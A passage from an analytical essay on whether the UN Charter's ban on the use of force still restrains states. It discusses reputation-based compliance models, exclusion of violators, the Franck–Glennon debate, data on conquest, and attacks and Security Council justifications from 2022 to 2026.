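The calculation can fail in two ways. G may be very large, either because the prize is valuable or because the government believes that an attack will save it from disaster. If G rises from 18 to 180 while d stays at 0.9, L has to rise from 2 to 20 to offset it. Other states could in principle impose such a loss, for instance by extending a ban on arms sales to all trade, but it is difficult to find enough states willing to do so.

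The other failure occurs when a state expects its reputation to stop mattering soon. If the government still values each year at 0.9 of the year before, but sees only an even chance each year that other states' trust will be useful to it in the next, the weight it gives the next year falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The limit drops from 18 to about 1.6, so even a modest temptation is enough to make it break the rules.

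| Weight on the next period (d) | Largest gain the state will forgo if L = 2 | Loss per period needed to offset a gain of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 162 |
| 0 | 0 | No loss is large enough |

Tougher penalties can offset a large gain from breaking the rules, but they become less useful as d falls. When d reaches zero, no future penalty deters, and only an immediate response, such as armed resistance, can change the result. A ruler who expects to be overthrown within weeks has a d close to zero, as does a government that expects to gain a lead large enough to end competition between states.

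Guzman accepted the first of these limits in the 2002 article. Because the penalties for breaking international law are modest, his model predicts that law will have the least influence where the stakes are highest, including in the laws of war and arms agreements. This seriously limits the model's use in explaining the ban on force.

### One state, several reputations

Even the modest penalties depend on how far distrust spreads. Guzman argues that a violation does the most harm to a state's reputation in the area of law where it occurs, and progressively less in more distant areas. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that the harm often does not spread very far. If a state had a single reputation, it should keep all its agreements about equally well, but states are reliable in some areas and unreliable in others. The United States, for example,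 had fallen behind on its UN dues while paying its NATO bills. Officials at each organization based their plans on the United States' record with that organization.

Downs and Jones illustrate the reasoning with a teenager who offers to build a website and turns out to know little about programming. Someone who has just met him may decide he is untrustworthy and cancel a plan to let him look after the house. A neighbour who has employed him for years will conclude only that he is a poor programmer. Governments likewise interpret a violation in light of what they already know. They should lower their trust in another agreement only if it is affected by the same kinds of pressure as the broken one and the violator values it no more.

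The war in Ukraine is an extreme case of separate reputations. Russian gas kept flowing to Europe through pipelines in Ukraine, under a contract signed in 2019, until the contract expired at the end of 2024. For almost three years, the two governments maintained this commercial arrangement while at war with each other because both still found it useful.

The condition about value also means that reputation protects strong states most, although weak states need the protection more. When Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American official lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone felt a need to reassure Germany, since German officials knew that the United States cared far more about Germany than about Haiti. By the same logic, when a great power breaks its word to a weak neighbour, its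 strong partners learn little about how it will treat them.

War may still damage a state's reputation more widely than most violations do. A major shock to security can also upset trade and human rights agreements, so Downs and Jones expect reputation to support compliance more in security and trade than in environmental law. Defensive alliances are also rarely tested, so other states have less evidence for telling one kind of reliability from another. These points support Guzman's view, but nobody has measured how much they increase L for a government considering an invasion.

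Downs and Jones classify most cases in which states punish an invasion by cutting trade as coercion, rather than as evidence that distrust has spread. They distinguish the two by where a state cuts back. A state worried about a violator's reliability cuts back where the next violation would hurt it most, whereas a state trying to coerce the violator cuts back where the violator will suffer most. By that test, Finland's application to NATO was a response to Russia's reputation, and the ban on Russian oil was coercion. The distinction matters because coercion lasts only as long as some state is willing to bear the burden of it.

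### Governments that leave before the bill arrives

Guzman's condition treats the state as one long-lived person, but the decision to attack is made by governments, which do not last as long. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that a government with two years left in office has little reason to count what the state will lose afterwards. With L = 2 and d = 0.9, it counts losses of 1.8 in the first year and 1.62 in the second, so the limit is 3.42 instead of 18. The government would therefore attack for a gain of 5, which a longer-lived decision-maker would refuse. Leaders also have less reason to protect the state's reputation by forgoing an attack, because the benefit may go to a successor from another party.

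Some leaders may look further ahead out of concern for their party, but parties also have to win the next election. Dictators vary even more in how far ahead they look, since a secure one may plan for decades and one facing a revolt may think only about surviving the month.

The damage to a state's reputation also depends on whom other governments blame. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the American reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed that administration, the next one could repair the damage quickly. If they blamed American voters, repairing it would take several elections. If they concluded that the constitution gives any president too much freedom in wartime, the damage could last for generations.

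The most lasting bad reputation may restrain a government least. If other states have long believed that every president will ignore the law when it suits him, they learn nothing new from one more violation. Reputation is then, in Brewster's phrase, "an indicator, not a cause, of compliance". After the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, American allies have to judge whether other presidents would make similar decisions. They may blame Donald Trump personally, but the executive branch has held since 1989 that the UN Charter does not bind the president in domestic law, which is a reason to think others would.

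Governments can also limit the damage from a violation by arguing. According to Morse and Pratt (2019), an accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident, and then tries to persuade its audience that it won't happen again, for instance by playing down what happened or promising to respect the rules. They developed this account from accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, but a government that calls a preventive strike "pre-emptive" is doing something similar. Such arguments are some evidence that governments expect violations to harm them. If the arguments succeed, the harm is smaller than the facts of the violation alone would suggest.

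More basically, Brewster objects that Guzman provides no way to measure reputational loss, so the theory can fit any outcome. Hockett made the same criticism of Goldsmith and Posner's "interest". The remedy is again to estimate L before the government decides. Even a rough ranking of which states would withdraw which kinds of cooperation would make the theory easier to test.

### A reputation for resolve

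An illegal attack can also earn a state a reputation for resolve, meaning that others expect it to risk war to get its way. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer, whose work Downs and Jones discuss, studied this kind of reputation. A government surrounded by rivals may value it more than a reputation for keeping its promises.

A reputation for resolve can offset the loss of trust. If an attack loses the state 2 a year in trust but gains it 1.5 a year by making rivals more cautious, the net loss is only 0.5 a year. With d at 0.9, the largest gain the state will forgo falls from 18 to 4.5. If the benefit from resolve exceeded 2 a year, the overall effect on the state's reputation would be a reason to attack.

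The two reputations came into conflict when Obama considered striking Syria in 2013. He had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and many critics said American threats would lose credibility if he did not strike. Striking to protect the country's reputation for carrying out threats would have put its reputation for respecting the Charter at risk.

Leaders may overrate the value of a reputation for resolve. Mercer found that American decision-makers did not seem to infer a rival's conduct in one area from its conduct in another, and Downs and Jones reject the claim that a NATO failure in Kosovo would have seriously weakened the alliance's promise to defend Western Europe. If they are right, the reputational gains from an illegal attack are as narrow as the reputational losses. But governments act on what they expect, so a president who believes that backing down will invite attacks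 everywhere has a strong motive to fight, even if he is wrong.

### Excluding the violator

If states react too weakly individually, they might organize their reaction. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) describes how a legal system can enforce its rules without police by denying violators the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had courts but no king or police. When someone became an outlaw, ordinary Icelanders enforced the sentence, mainly by refusing to deal with him. The World Trade Organization works similarly. Its officials cannot fine a member that breaks the trade rules, but they can authorize the injured state to withdraw trade benefits up to an approved amount.

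Hathaway and Shapiro offer outcasting as an answer to critics who say international law is not really law because nobody enforces it. Outcasting raises L in Guzman's condition, and it can do so even where breaking the rule in return would be absurd. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, would not answer a breach by releasing more ozone-destroying chemicals, but they can suspend the violator's right to trade in them.

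The Charter provides for enforcement by both exclusion and armed force. When states fought for South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1991 with the Security Council's approval, they were using force to enforce the ban on force, which Hathaway and Shapiro treat as separate from exclusion. The Council can also order exclusion. In 1992 it required every state to cut air links with Libya and stop selling it arms, in response to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya surrendered the two suspects in 1999. Exclusion probably contributed, but the surrender took seven years and the demand was limited. It would be much harder to make a government give up a conquest on which its survival depended.

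A shared benefit can also be too important to withhold as punishment. Brewster observes that expelling a state from a climate treaty for polluting too much would harm the climate further, and that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons presents the same problem. States that want to punish a nuclear-armed aggressor still need it to accept limits on its arsenal.

Exclusion has little effect on states that are already isolated. By 2011 Burma's military rulers had so few ties to other countries that there was little left to cut, and Hathaway and Shapiro remark that "it is impossible to further outcast a voluntary outcast". They consider the lack of violence the method's greatest limitation. A port can forbid an unsafe tanker to sail, but if the captain ignores the order, someone has to stop the ship by force. Exclusion also cannot stop an army that is already advancing.

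### When the violator is too large

States lose more by excluding a state that contributes more to the benefits they share. In a dispute between Antigua and the United States over internet gambling, the World Trade Organization authorized Antigua to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, much less than Antigua had requested. Hathaway and Shapiro report that Antigua had not used this right. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and Antigua also relied on it for regional security.

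A larger group of states has more power, but each member may hope that the others will act. Consider a violator with twenty trading partners. Each partner that joins a boycott raises the chance that the violator will withdraw its army by two percentage points, and each values the withdrawal at 100, so joining brings a partner an expected gain of 2. If the violator is small and a boycott costs each partner 0.5, all of them have reason to join. If it is large and the cost is 5, none of them does, although each would have an expected gain of 40 for that cost if all twenty joined.

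Hathaway and Shapiro would solve this problem by making exclusion mandatory. For the ban on force, the Security Council would have to order the exclusion, and a permanent member can veto any order against itself. Taking part in excluding the largest states therefore has to be voluntary, and the states with most to lose from it are likely not to join.

Russia's experience after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 largely fits this account. The Council of Europe expelled it within weeks, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. But Russia kept its permanent seat on the Security Council, and China and India bought much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted. Its economy shrank slightly in 2022 and grew again in 2023. These penalties harmed Russia but did not make it withdraw, and its army was still fighting more than three years after the invasion.

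This is weaker evidence about whether the threat of exclusion can prevent a war. A government can take into account only the losses it expects, and Moscow may have underestimated L because the reaction to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had been much milder. If Western governments had credibly committed to the later measures before the 2022 invasion, Moscow's calculation would have been different, but its decision might have been the same.

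The United States is even harder to exclude. No government imposed trade sanctions on it for invading Iraq in 2003. But Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, which forced the Pentagon to abandon its plan for a large northern front. Refusing specific help does less harm to the state that refuses than a boycott would, and it takes effect before the war begins. Turkish legislators had several reasons for their vote, including strong public opposition to the war. The United States still invaded from the south.

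A great power might also hold back even if it expects no one to punish it. *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* proposes that a state may comply because its own violation would set a precedent that weakens a rule it values. A government content with its borders, for instance, may not want to help make conquest normal again. This motive does not depend on other states' willingness to give up trade, so it could restrain even a state too large to exclude. But the government must expect to need the rule later, and the motive, like reputation, loses its force when the government expects that no rival will be able to threaten it.

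## Is the ban on force a dead letter?

A state that holds back for fear of setting a bad precedent must believe that the ban on force still has some authority to lose. International lawyers have disagreed about whether it does since at least 1970, partly because they have different ideas of what would make the rule dead. The ban could be considered dead if states used force whenever they saw an advantage. It could also be considered dead if they stopped justifying their attacks under the Charter, whether or not they attacked more often, or if uninvolved governments stopped raising legal objections to invasions.

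A rule can be dead by one of these tests and alive by another. Many people hide cash earnings from the tax office, but hardly any claim that they owe no tax on them. Judged by conduct, the law is weak, but the excuses people make to an inspector suggest that they know it applies to them.

### Franck's charge and Henkin's reply

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), Franck mainly accused states of disregarding the ban. In the Charter's first twenty-five years, Britain, France, India, North Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States had all used unlawful force, and national interest had usually prevailed over the treaty. Franck thought the drafters had prepared for armies crossing frontiers, but after 1945 governments often armed rebels in other countries instead, and outsiders could rarely establish who had started the fighting. When American troops landed in Lebanon in 1958, the Lebanese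 government was accusing the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, of sending in fighters and weapons, but UN observers had found little sign of infiltration on the scale alleged. Nuclear missiles had also made it dangerous to wait for an armed attack.

The superpowers had also made exceptions for their own regions. In 1965, with American troops in the Dominican Republic, President Lyndon Johnson said his goal was to "help prevent another Communist state in this hemisphere". Three years later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and told the Security Council that events there concerned only the Czechoslovak people and the socialist states. Each superpower could use the other's reasoning. Franck regretted the outcome and warned that living by power alone was nerve-racking and costly.

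Louis Henkin replied in 1971 with "The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated." He objected that Franck judged the law only by its failures. A list of invasions leaves out those that governments considered and dropped, just as a list of murders leaves out those that the law deterred. Henkin accepted that nobody could measure such deterrence, but pointed out that traditional war between states had become less common. He believed that governments had come to regard war as something one does not do, and so were quicker to decide that their interests did not require it.

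Both men had little evidence. Franck counted violations without estimating how often states had been tempted to break the ban, and Henkin took a decline in war as evidence that the ban deterred states, though nuclear weapons might also explain the decline. The dispute has resumed after most major uses of force since. The German lawyer Claus Kress recalled Franck's question in a Just Security essay after the strikes on Syria in April 2018, and Ginsburg (2022) recalled it in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law* after Russia invaded Ukraine.

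### Glennon's case that disuse has voided the rule

The American lawyer Michael Glennon turned Franck's complaint into a general theory of desuetude, the lapse of a law through disuse. Anderson (2005), in *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"*, praised the theory as pathbreaking and reprinted its central claim that if states violate a treaty or customary rule too often, a new rule replaces it that leaves them free to do as they like. Glennon reasons that international rules depend on the consent of states, and that states' actions are better evidence of that consent than their words.

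In a 2001 book, Glennon concluded that the use of force was "no longer subject—if it ever was subject—to the rule of law". In November 2002, four months before the invasion of Iraq, he wrote in The New York Times that "it would not be unlawful to attack Iraq, even without Security Council approval". The international lawyer Marcelo Kohen replied in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?* that this was a radical assertion without a solid basis in legal reasoning.

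Many defenders of the ban accept that decades of practice have loosened Article 51, so that a state no longer has to wait for an armed attack to occur. Glennon (2004), in *Remarks by Michael J. Glennon*, raises an awkward question for them by asking why the same practice should have modernized the exception without also destroying the rule. The best answer is probably that governments that struck first asked others to accept a wider exception, not a right to attack whenever they please.

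Glennon gives no figure for how many violations are too many. He replies that lawyers face the same difficulty when they decide whether enough states have followed a practice to make it binding custom. That is fair, but the answer still depends heavily on the judgement of whoever does the counting, and Franck's main objection concerned who that should be. In Glennon and Franck's *Correspondence*, a 2006 exchange of letters, Franck insisted that only a legitimate institution can declare a rule lapsed, and that a state trying to escape the rule has no right to do so. He reminded Glennon of Glennon's own earlier article on the treaty that restricts the ivory trade. Poachers and governments had flouted that treaty too, but Glennon had recommended reforming it rather than concluding that everyone was free to hunt elephants. Glennon protested that he was describing how violations erode a rule,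 not recommending them.

According to Glennon's *Utopian Quibbling* (2018), Goldsmith thinks the doubts about what the Charter means and whether it works differ little from the doubts about the American Constitution's rules on going to war. American lawyers do not usually conclude that those rules have ceased to be law.

Glennon's position is also less drastic than it sounds, because he denies only that a "failed" rule is binding. He grants that such a rule can still influence governments, much as social norms influence individuals, though he expects law to matter least when a government believes its survival is at stake. He also admits that announcing a rule's death can hasten it, and that pretending a rule exists can make states follow it for a while. Even so, he wants lawyers to report what they find, because people who have heard them exaggerate will not believe them when they tell the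 truth.

### What an excuse can prove

In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice had to decide how far a rule can remain law when states break it. A reservation in the United States' acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from applying the Charter itself, so they asked whether the ban on force also existed as customary law. Both governments said it did, but the judges said that this was not enough and that they also had to examine state practice.

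Paragraph 186 of the judgment sets out the test the judges applied. States' conduct should generally fit the rule, though not perfectly, and other states should generally have treated conduct that doesn't fit as a breach, not as a sign that the rule has changed. In its best-known passage, the paragraph adds that when a state appears to break a rule but claims to fall within one of the rule's own exceptions, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the claim is justified, because a state that claims an exception accepts that the rule exists.

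This reasoning makes it very hard for a rule to lapse. If ten governments invade their neighbours and all ten falsely plead self-defence, the tenth lie confirms the ban as much as the first. The requirement that conduct generally fit the rule guards against that absurdity, but the judges set no threshold for it, just as Glennon set none for desuetude. They inferred whether states believed themselves bound partly from governments' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions against the use of force, and voting for such a resolution demands little of a state. Judges can rely on paragraph 186 to decide whether to go on applying the ban, but it is a poor guide to whether the ban restrains anybody.

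The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, but it had never sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires. The judges thought this omission was hard to reconcile with the American government's professed belief that it was acting in self-defence. American diplomats had themselves argued in the Council that a state's failure to report contradicted its claim to be acting in collective self-defence. The judges did not treat the missing report as a separate violation, because the duty to report comes from the Charter and not from custom.

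### Whether conquest has stopped

Researchers can count conquests, whereas arguments over excuses depend on interpretation. Hathaway and Shapiro made the best-known count for *The Internationalists* (2017), which credits the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 with ending the legal right of conquest. With eighteen law students, they examined all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict. They summarized the results in an article that Gulf News published as *Outlawing war, it actually worked*.

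| | 1816 to 1928 | After 1948 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | About 1.2 | 0.26 | 78% |
| Territory taken per year, in square miles | 114,088 | 5,772 | 95% |
| Chance that a given state suffers a conquest in a year | 1.33% | 0.17% | 87% |

At the earlier rate, a state could expect to lose territory about once in 75 years, compared with about once in 600 at the later rate. The average conquest also shrank, from roughly 95,000 square miles to 22,000.

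Conquest continued between 1929 and 1948, but the victors of the Second World War reversed nearly all of it, apart from the Soviet Union's gains. Hathaway and Shapiro stress that the reversals reached back to 1928, when states signed the pact, and not just to 1939, when the war began in Europe. They argue that the pact made conquest less valuable. Before 1928 a victorious state became the lawful owner of what it took, but afterwards other states refused to recognize its title.

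The timing is the weakest part of this argument. In "Trade, Statehood, and Conquest", published in *Humanity*, the historian Nicholas Mulder shows that conquest had declined well before the pact. Imperial powers took nearly 9 million square kilometres in the 1880s, but forcible conquest almost ceased after the Polish-Soviet War ended in March 1921. Mulder finds only two cases over the next seven years, totalling about 2,800 square kilometres. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania occupied the Klaipėda region on the Baltic coast. An average from 1816 to 1928 hides this decline because it combines the 1880s with the 1920s.

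Mulder's finding also makes the 1928 cut-off weaker evidence. If states conquered almost nothing between 1921 and 1928, the Allies would have reversed nearly the same conquests had they started from any other year in that period. They also didn't keep strictly to 1928, since they stripped Japan of Taiwan and Korea, which it had acquired in 1895 and 1910.

Mulder thinks the League of Nations, founded in 1920, deserves at least as much credit as the pact for ending recognized conquest, and that growing economic ties made the pact possible. He argues that the great powers signed it in earnest because they were content with the territory they held, an explanation close to Goldsmith and Posner's coincidence of interest. In Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), the political scientist John Mueller attributes the change to revulsion at the First World War and thinks the following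 eighty years would have been little different without the pact.

Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rapid change in law and practice in the 1930s and 1940s is hard to explain without the outlawing of war. They cite the American refusal, based on the pact, to recognize Japan's conquests in China. They accept that nuclear weapons and trade also reduced conquest, but argue that both explanations depend on a world in which seizing land no longer gives a state title to it. Their evidence shows that the pact gave officials a legal reason for refusing recognition and that officials used it, but not that conquest would have continued without that reason.

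In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, the American political scientist Dan Altman (2020) counts attempts at conquest, including those that failed. Altman finds that attempts to take over entire states declined, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized. Before 1945, governments seeking conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. More recently, they have tended to seize a small area, often with few inhabitants and no garrison, and gamble that the victim will not fight to get it back. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, extends this work and covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The book traces many wars since 1945 to seizures of this kind that went wrong.

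If respect for borders had caused the decline, small seizures should have become rarer too, but they have not. Altman infers that governments are avoiding war more than changes to the map. A defender of the Charter could welcome this, because Article 2(4) is a rule about force and a government afraid of starting a war more or less complies with it. But landing troops on another state's uninhabited island also breaks the ban. Governments seem to have given up dangerous seizures but still make less risky ones that are also illegal, which fits fear of war better than respect for law. Altman's data cannot show how much of that fear comes from nuclear weapons, economic loss or the expected reactions of other states to a breach of the Charter.

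*Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani 2009) uses treaties to measure the strength of the norm over two centuries. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, while treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more. These bans may not have caused the fighting, since states may sign them because they already fear an attack. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, not from the treaties' direct influence on their signatories, which suggests that objections from third parties matter a great deal.

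Counts of conquest miss much of what Article 2(4) forbids. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, credits norms with the decline in conquest after 1945 but notes that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without wanting their land. Those invasions moved no borders, so a count of conquests could fall to zero while great powers kept invading.

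### Four attacks since 2022

Russia's war against Ukraine is an old-style war of conquest. Russia has occupied about 45,000 square miles, a fifth of the country, and in September 2022 it declared four Ukrainian regions annexed. By Hathaway and Shapiro's figures, the occupied area equals nearly eight years of conquest at the average rate since 1948, but less than half of what states took in an average year before 1928.

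The other three attacks were not attempts to take territory. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 and 22 June. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and carried off Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a far larger campaign against Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

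The fighting also affected states outside the dispute. By April 2026 American warships were enforcing a blockade of Iranian ports, in part by attacking neutral vessels. The traditional law of blockade lets a state at war stop neutral ships, but the UN Charter forbids it to use force against countries that have not attacked anyone. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, conclude that the United States appears to have broken this rule in its actions against four countries.

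This record is damaging, but it does not show that states generally disregard the ban. Three governments carried out the four attacks, and most of the UN's 193 members have attacked no one in the same period. Two of the three, however, are permanent members of the Security Council, and the United States protects the third there. A simple count of violations would give these attacks no more weight than a skirmish between two small armies. Other governments are also more likely to copy a great power than a minor state. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that the United States has created several precedents at once, including its threats of force against Greenland, and that regional powers have already acted similarly.

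### What the attackers told the Security Council

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a standard for comparison. Rouven Diekjobst recalls in *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the United States and Britain relied on a chain of Council resolutions. They argued that Resolution 1441 of 2002 revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990 over Kuwait. Most lawyers rejected the argument, but it was a legal one, and the two states meant it to persuade other governments.

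Russia's justification in 2022 was thinner, though it still used the Charter's terms. On the day of the invasion, Russia sent the Council the text of a speech in which Vladimir Putin invoked Article 51. He claimed to be defending two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, which Russia had recognized as independent states three days earlier.

Israel and the United States also wrote to the Council about their strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Xu (2025) describes both letters in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*. In its letter of 17 June, Israel presented the operation as a last resort against imminent missile and proxy attacks. In its letter of 27 June, the United States claimed collective self-defence on Israel's behalf and pointed to Iran's nuclear capacity and its arming of proxies. Xu finds no Iranian attack, under way or about to begin, that could have justified the first Israeli strikes. Israeli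 officials had described the threat as a nuclear weapon that Iran might acquire in the future, which makes the strikes preventive.

Some lawyers defended Israel by arguing that the two countries were already at war, so Israel needed no new justification. Xu, citing the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt, replies that a major change in the fighting after a lull calls for a fresh assessment. This seems right, because otherwise a single exchange of fire could license a surprise attack years later.

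The raid on Caracas broke the pattern. The United States sent the Council no Article 51 report, and its official statement there did not try to justify the operation under the Charter, according to Alexianu's *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition* (2026). American officials called the raid law enforcement against an indicted drug trafficker. The U.S. ambassador to the UN mentioned Article 51 once in a television interview and seems not to have repeated it. Stephen Miller, the president's deputy chief of staff, said that the world "is governed by strength", force and power.

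Alexianu argues that this silence protected the content of the rule. The International Court explained in the Nicaragua case that a state that breaks a customary rule can help to change it by claiming a new right or exception, if other states accept the claim in principle. The United States made no such claim, so other states had nothing to accept. But Alexianu also sees a danger in the silence. A government that offers no excuse leaves the content of the rule unchanged, but it shows that it sees no need to justify itself under the rule and, by the reasoning of paragraph 186, does not confirm the rule.

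American officials were invoking the Charter again within weeks. By mid-March 2026 the United States had written to the Security Council about the new war with Iran, and the State Department's opinion followed in April. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argued in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

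Officials' public arguments were no better. Trump listed hostile Iranian acts going back to 1979, although self-defence does not cover retaliation for past wrongs. He said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States, a capability that Chatham House puts five to ten years away. Israel called its attack pre-emptive but confirmed that it and the United States had planned it for months. Trump had also claimed that the strikes of June 2025 set back Iran's nuclear programme by several years, which made it harder to argue that a new attack could not wait. Omani mediators reported that Iran had just agreed to important concessions in nuclear talks.

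The United States invoked self-defence for Iran but not for Venezuela, and the reason is uncertain. It may be that a raid lasting hours needs little outside help, while a long war depends on bases, airspace and the cooperation of governments that may want a legal argument to show their own parliaments. If so, the ban still imposed a small burden on the United States, but only because other governments cared about it.

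### Who objected

After Russia invaded Ukraine, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore the aggression and demand that Russia withdraw. Five voted against and 35 abstained. In October 2022, 143 states rejected Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory. In February 2025 a similar resolution received only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. Much of that drop reflects weariness with the war and a reversal of American policy. Few of the governments that switched to abstention had come to see the invasion as lawful, and very few recognize the annexations.

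Reactions to the strikes of June 2025 were more divided. Xu reports that many Security Council members condemned Israel's attack and that none endorsed it. But the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and some Western governments supported the American strikes.

Accounts of the reaction to Maduro's capture appear to conflict. Alexianu cites a compilation that records critical responses from 119 states (about 63 per cent of all responses listed), mixed or neutral ones from 46 states and organizations, and supportive ones from 25. Diekjobst, writing less than two weeks after the raid, found that the most common response was apparent indifference. Joint statements may explain part of the difference. In the Council, a representative of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, condemned the raid as aggression, and a compiler may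 credit such a statement to governments that said little themselves.

The two accounts agree about America's allies. The European Union declared that states must uphold international law without saying who had broken it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the legal assessment "complex", and the Greek prime minister said it was not the time to comment on legality. None of the 25 supportive governments argued that the raid was lawful. They were evidently willing to be seen as America's friends but not to defend a new exception to the ban. That reluctance is modest evidence that the rule still has some influence on them.

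The Iran war drew the fewest objections. Chatham House found that at the Council's emergency meeting on 28 February, only Colombia, Russia and China framed their statements around the violation of the ban. Others called for respect for international law in general terms, and much of the debate concerned Iran's own record and its strikes on neighbouring countries. The speakers may have been reacting to Iran's unpopularity, and to missile strikes on states they had ties with, more than expressing a view of the law.

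The law does not automatically change when states fail to protest. Custom changes only when states broadly accept a new rule with little or no objection, and most lawyers think the ban on aggression is even harder to change because they regard it as peremptory. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats silence as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that depends on American troops or weapons may stay silent out of prudence. But other governments cannot see its motive, and a ruler planning an attack is likely to notice only that the last one drew little protest.

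Diekjobst doubts that such prudence is necessary. France and Germany openly opposed the invasion of Iraq, and their friendly relations with the United States survived. That comparison may be too hopeful for 2026, since the Bush administration did not threaten to take territory from a NATO ally. A government that accused Russia of aggression but will not accuse the United States will also find it harder to rally other states against the next Russian or Chinese attack, because those states can say it applies the law only to its opponents.

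The ban has weakened unevenly. Many governments still refuse to accept annexation, even by a nuclear power, but far fewer will condemn an attack on the weapons programme of a state they distrust. A government considering such a preventive strike could reasonably expect little legal protest from its friends, so it would need other reasons to hold back.

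## Why the United States did not strike the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes

In the early Cold War, American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and China as each worked towards nuclear weapons. The United States attacked neither. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and China tested its first in October 1964. Officials recorded many of their reasons in secret papers that the government has since released, so historians do not have to infer the motives from the outcome alone.

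Scott Silverstone, an American political scientist, attributes part of this restraint to a norm against preventive war. In the Cold War crises he studied, Americans considered such a war "contrary to the American character and its traditions of foreign policy", according to the Carnegie Council's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), an announcement of his book of the same name. On this view, leaders held back partly because an unprovoked attack did not fit their idea of their own country. This explanation is moral rather than legal, since a president can find a surprise attack shameful without considering Article 2(4).

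### The years of the American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some officers wanted to keep that monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were realistic instead of idealistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes similar reasoning among air power theorists. They thought that because no defence could stop every bomber, the logical course was to destroy the enemy's bombers first, and one general likewise argued for attacking to prevent an attack.

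Groves's complaint gives Silverstone some support, because Groves favoured an attack and named idealism as the obstacle. But there were also large military obstacles. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for bombing seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither make Moscow surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

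American officials also thought they had time before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A government that expects four more years of nuclear monopoly has little reason to start a world war, whatever its moral views, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence for a norm against preventive war.

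### The case against war in NSC-68

After the Soviet test, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. A team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, produced the National Security Council paper *NSC 68* in April 1950. *NSC 68* compared four courses (existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength) and recommended the build-up.

The team rejected war for military reasons first. Atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate, and Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. The long struggle that followed would ruin Western Europe. Apart from this, the team wrote, a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". The public would probably rally to the war effort, but the shock of responsibility for the attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would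 doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after a victory.

NSC 68 held that these considerations were no less weighty for being impossible to measure, and that they ruled out an attack unless it was demonstrably a response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". This exception allows pre-emptive but not preventive force. It is close to Webster's formula from the Caroline dispute, though the paper does not cite it.

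This is unusually good evidence for Silverstone's argument. The paper was secret, and its drafters wanted a tougher policy towards Moscow, so they had little reason to pose as pacifists. But most of the passage predicts how other people would feel. A planner with no scruples could also have warned that the public and the allies would find the attack repugnant and that this would spoil the victory. The drafters also believed that an attack would fail to defeat the Soviet Union, so they could have rejected it on practical grounds alone.

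### Officials who argued for war in public

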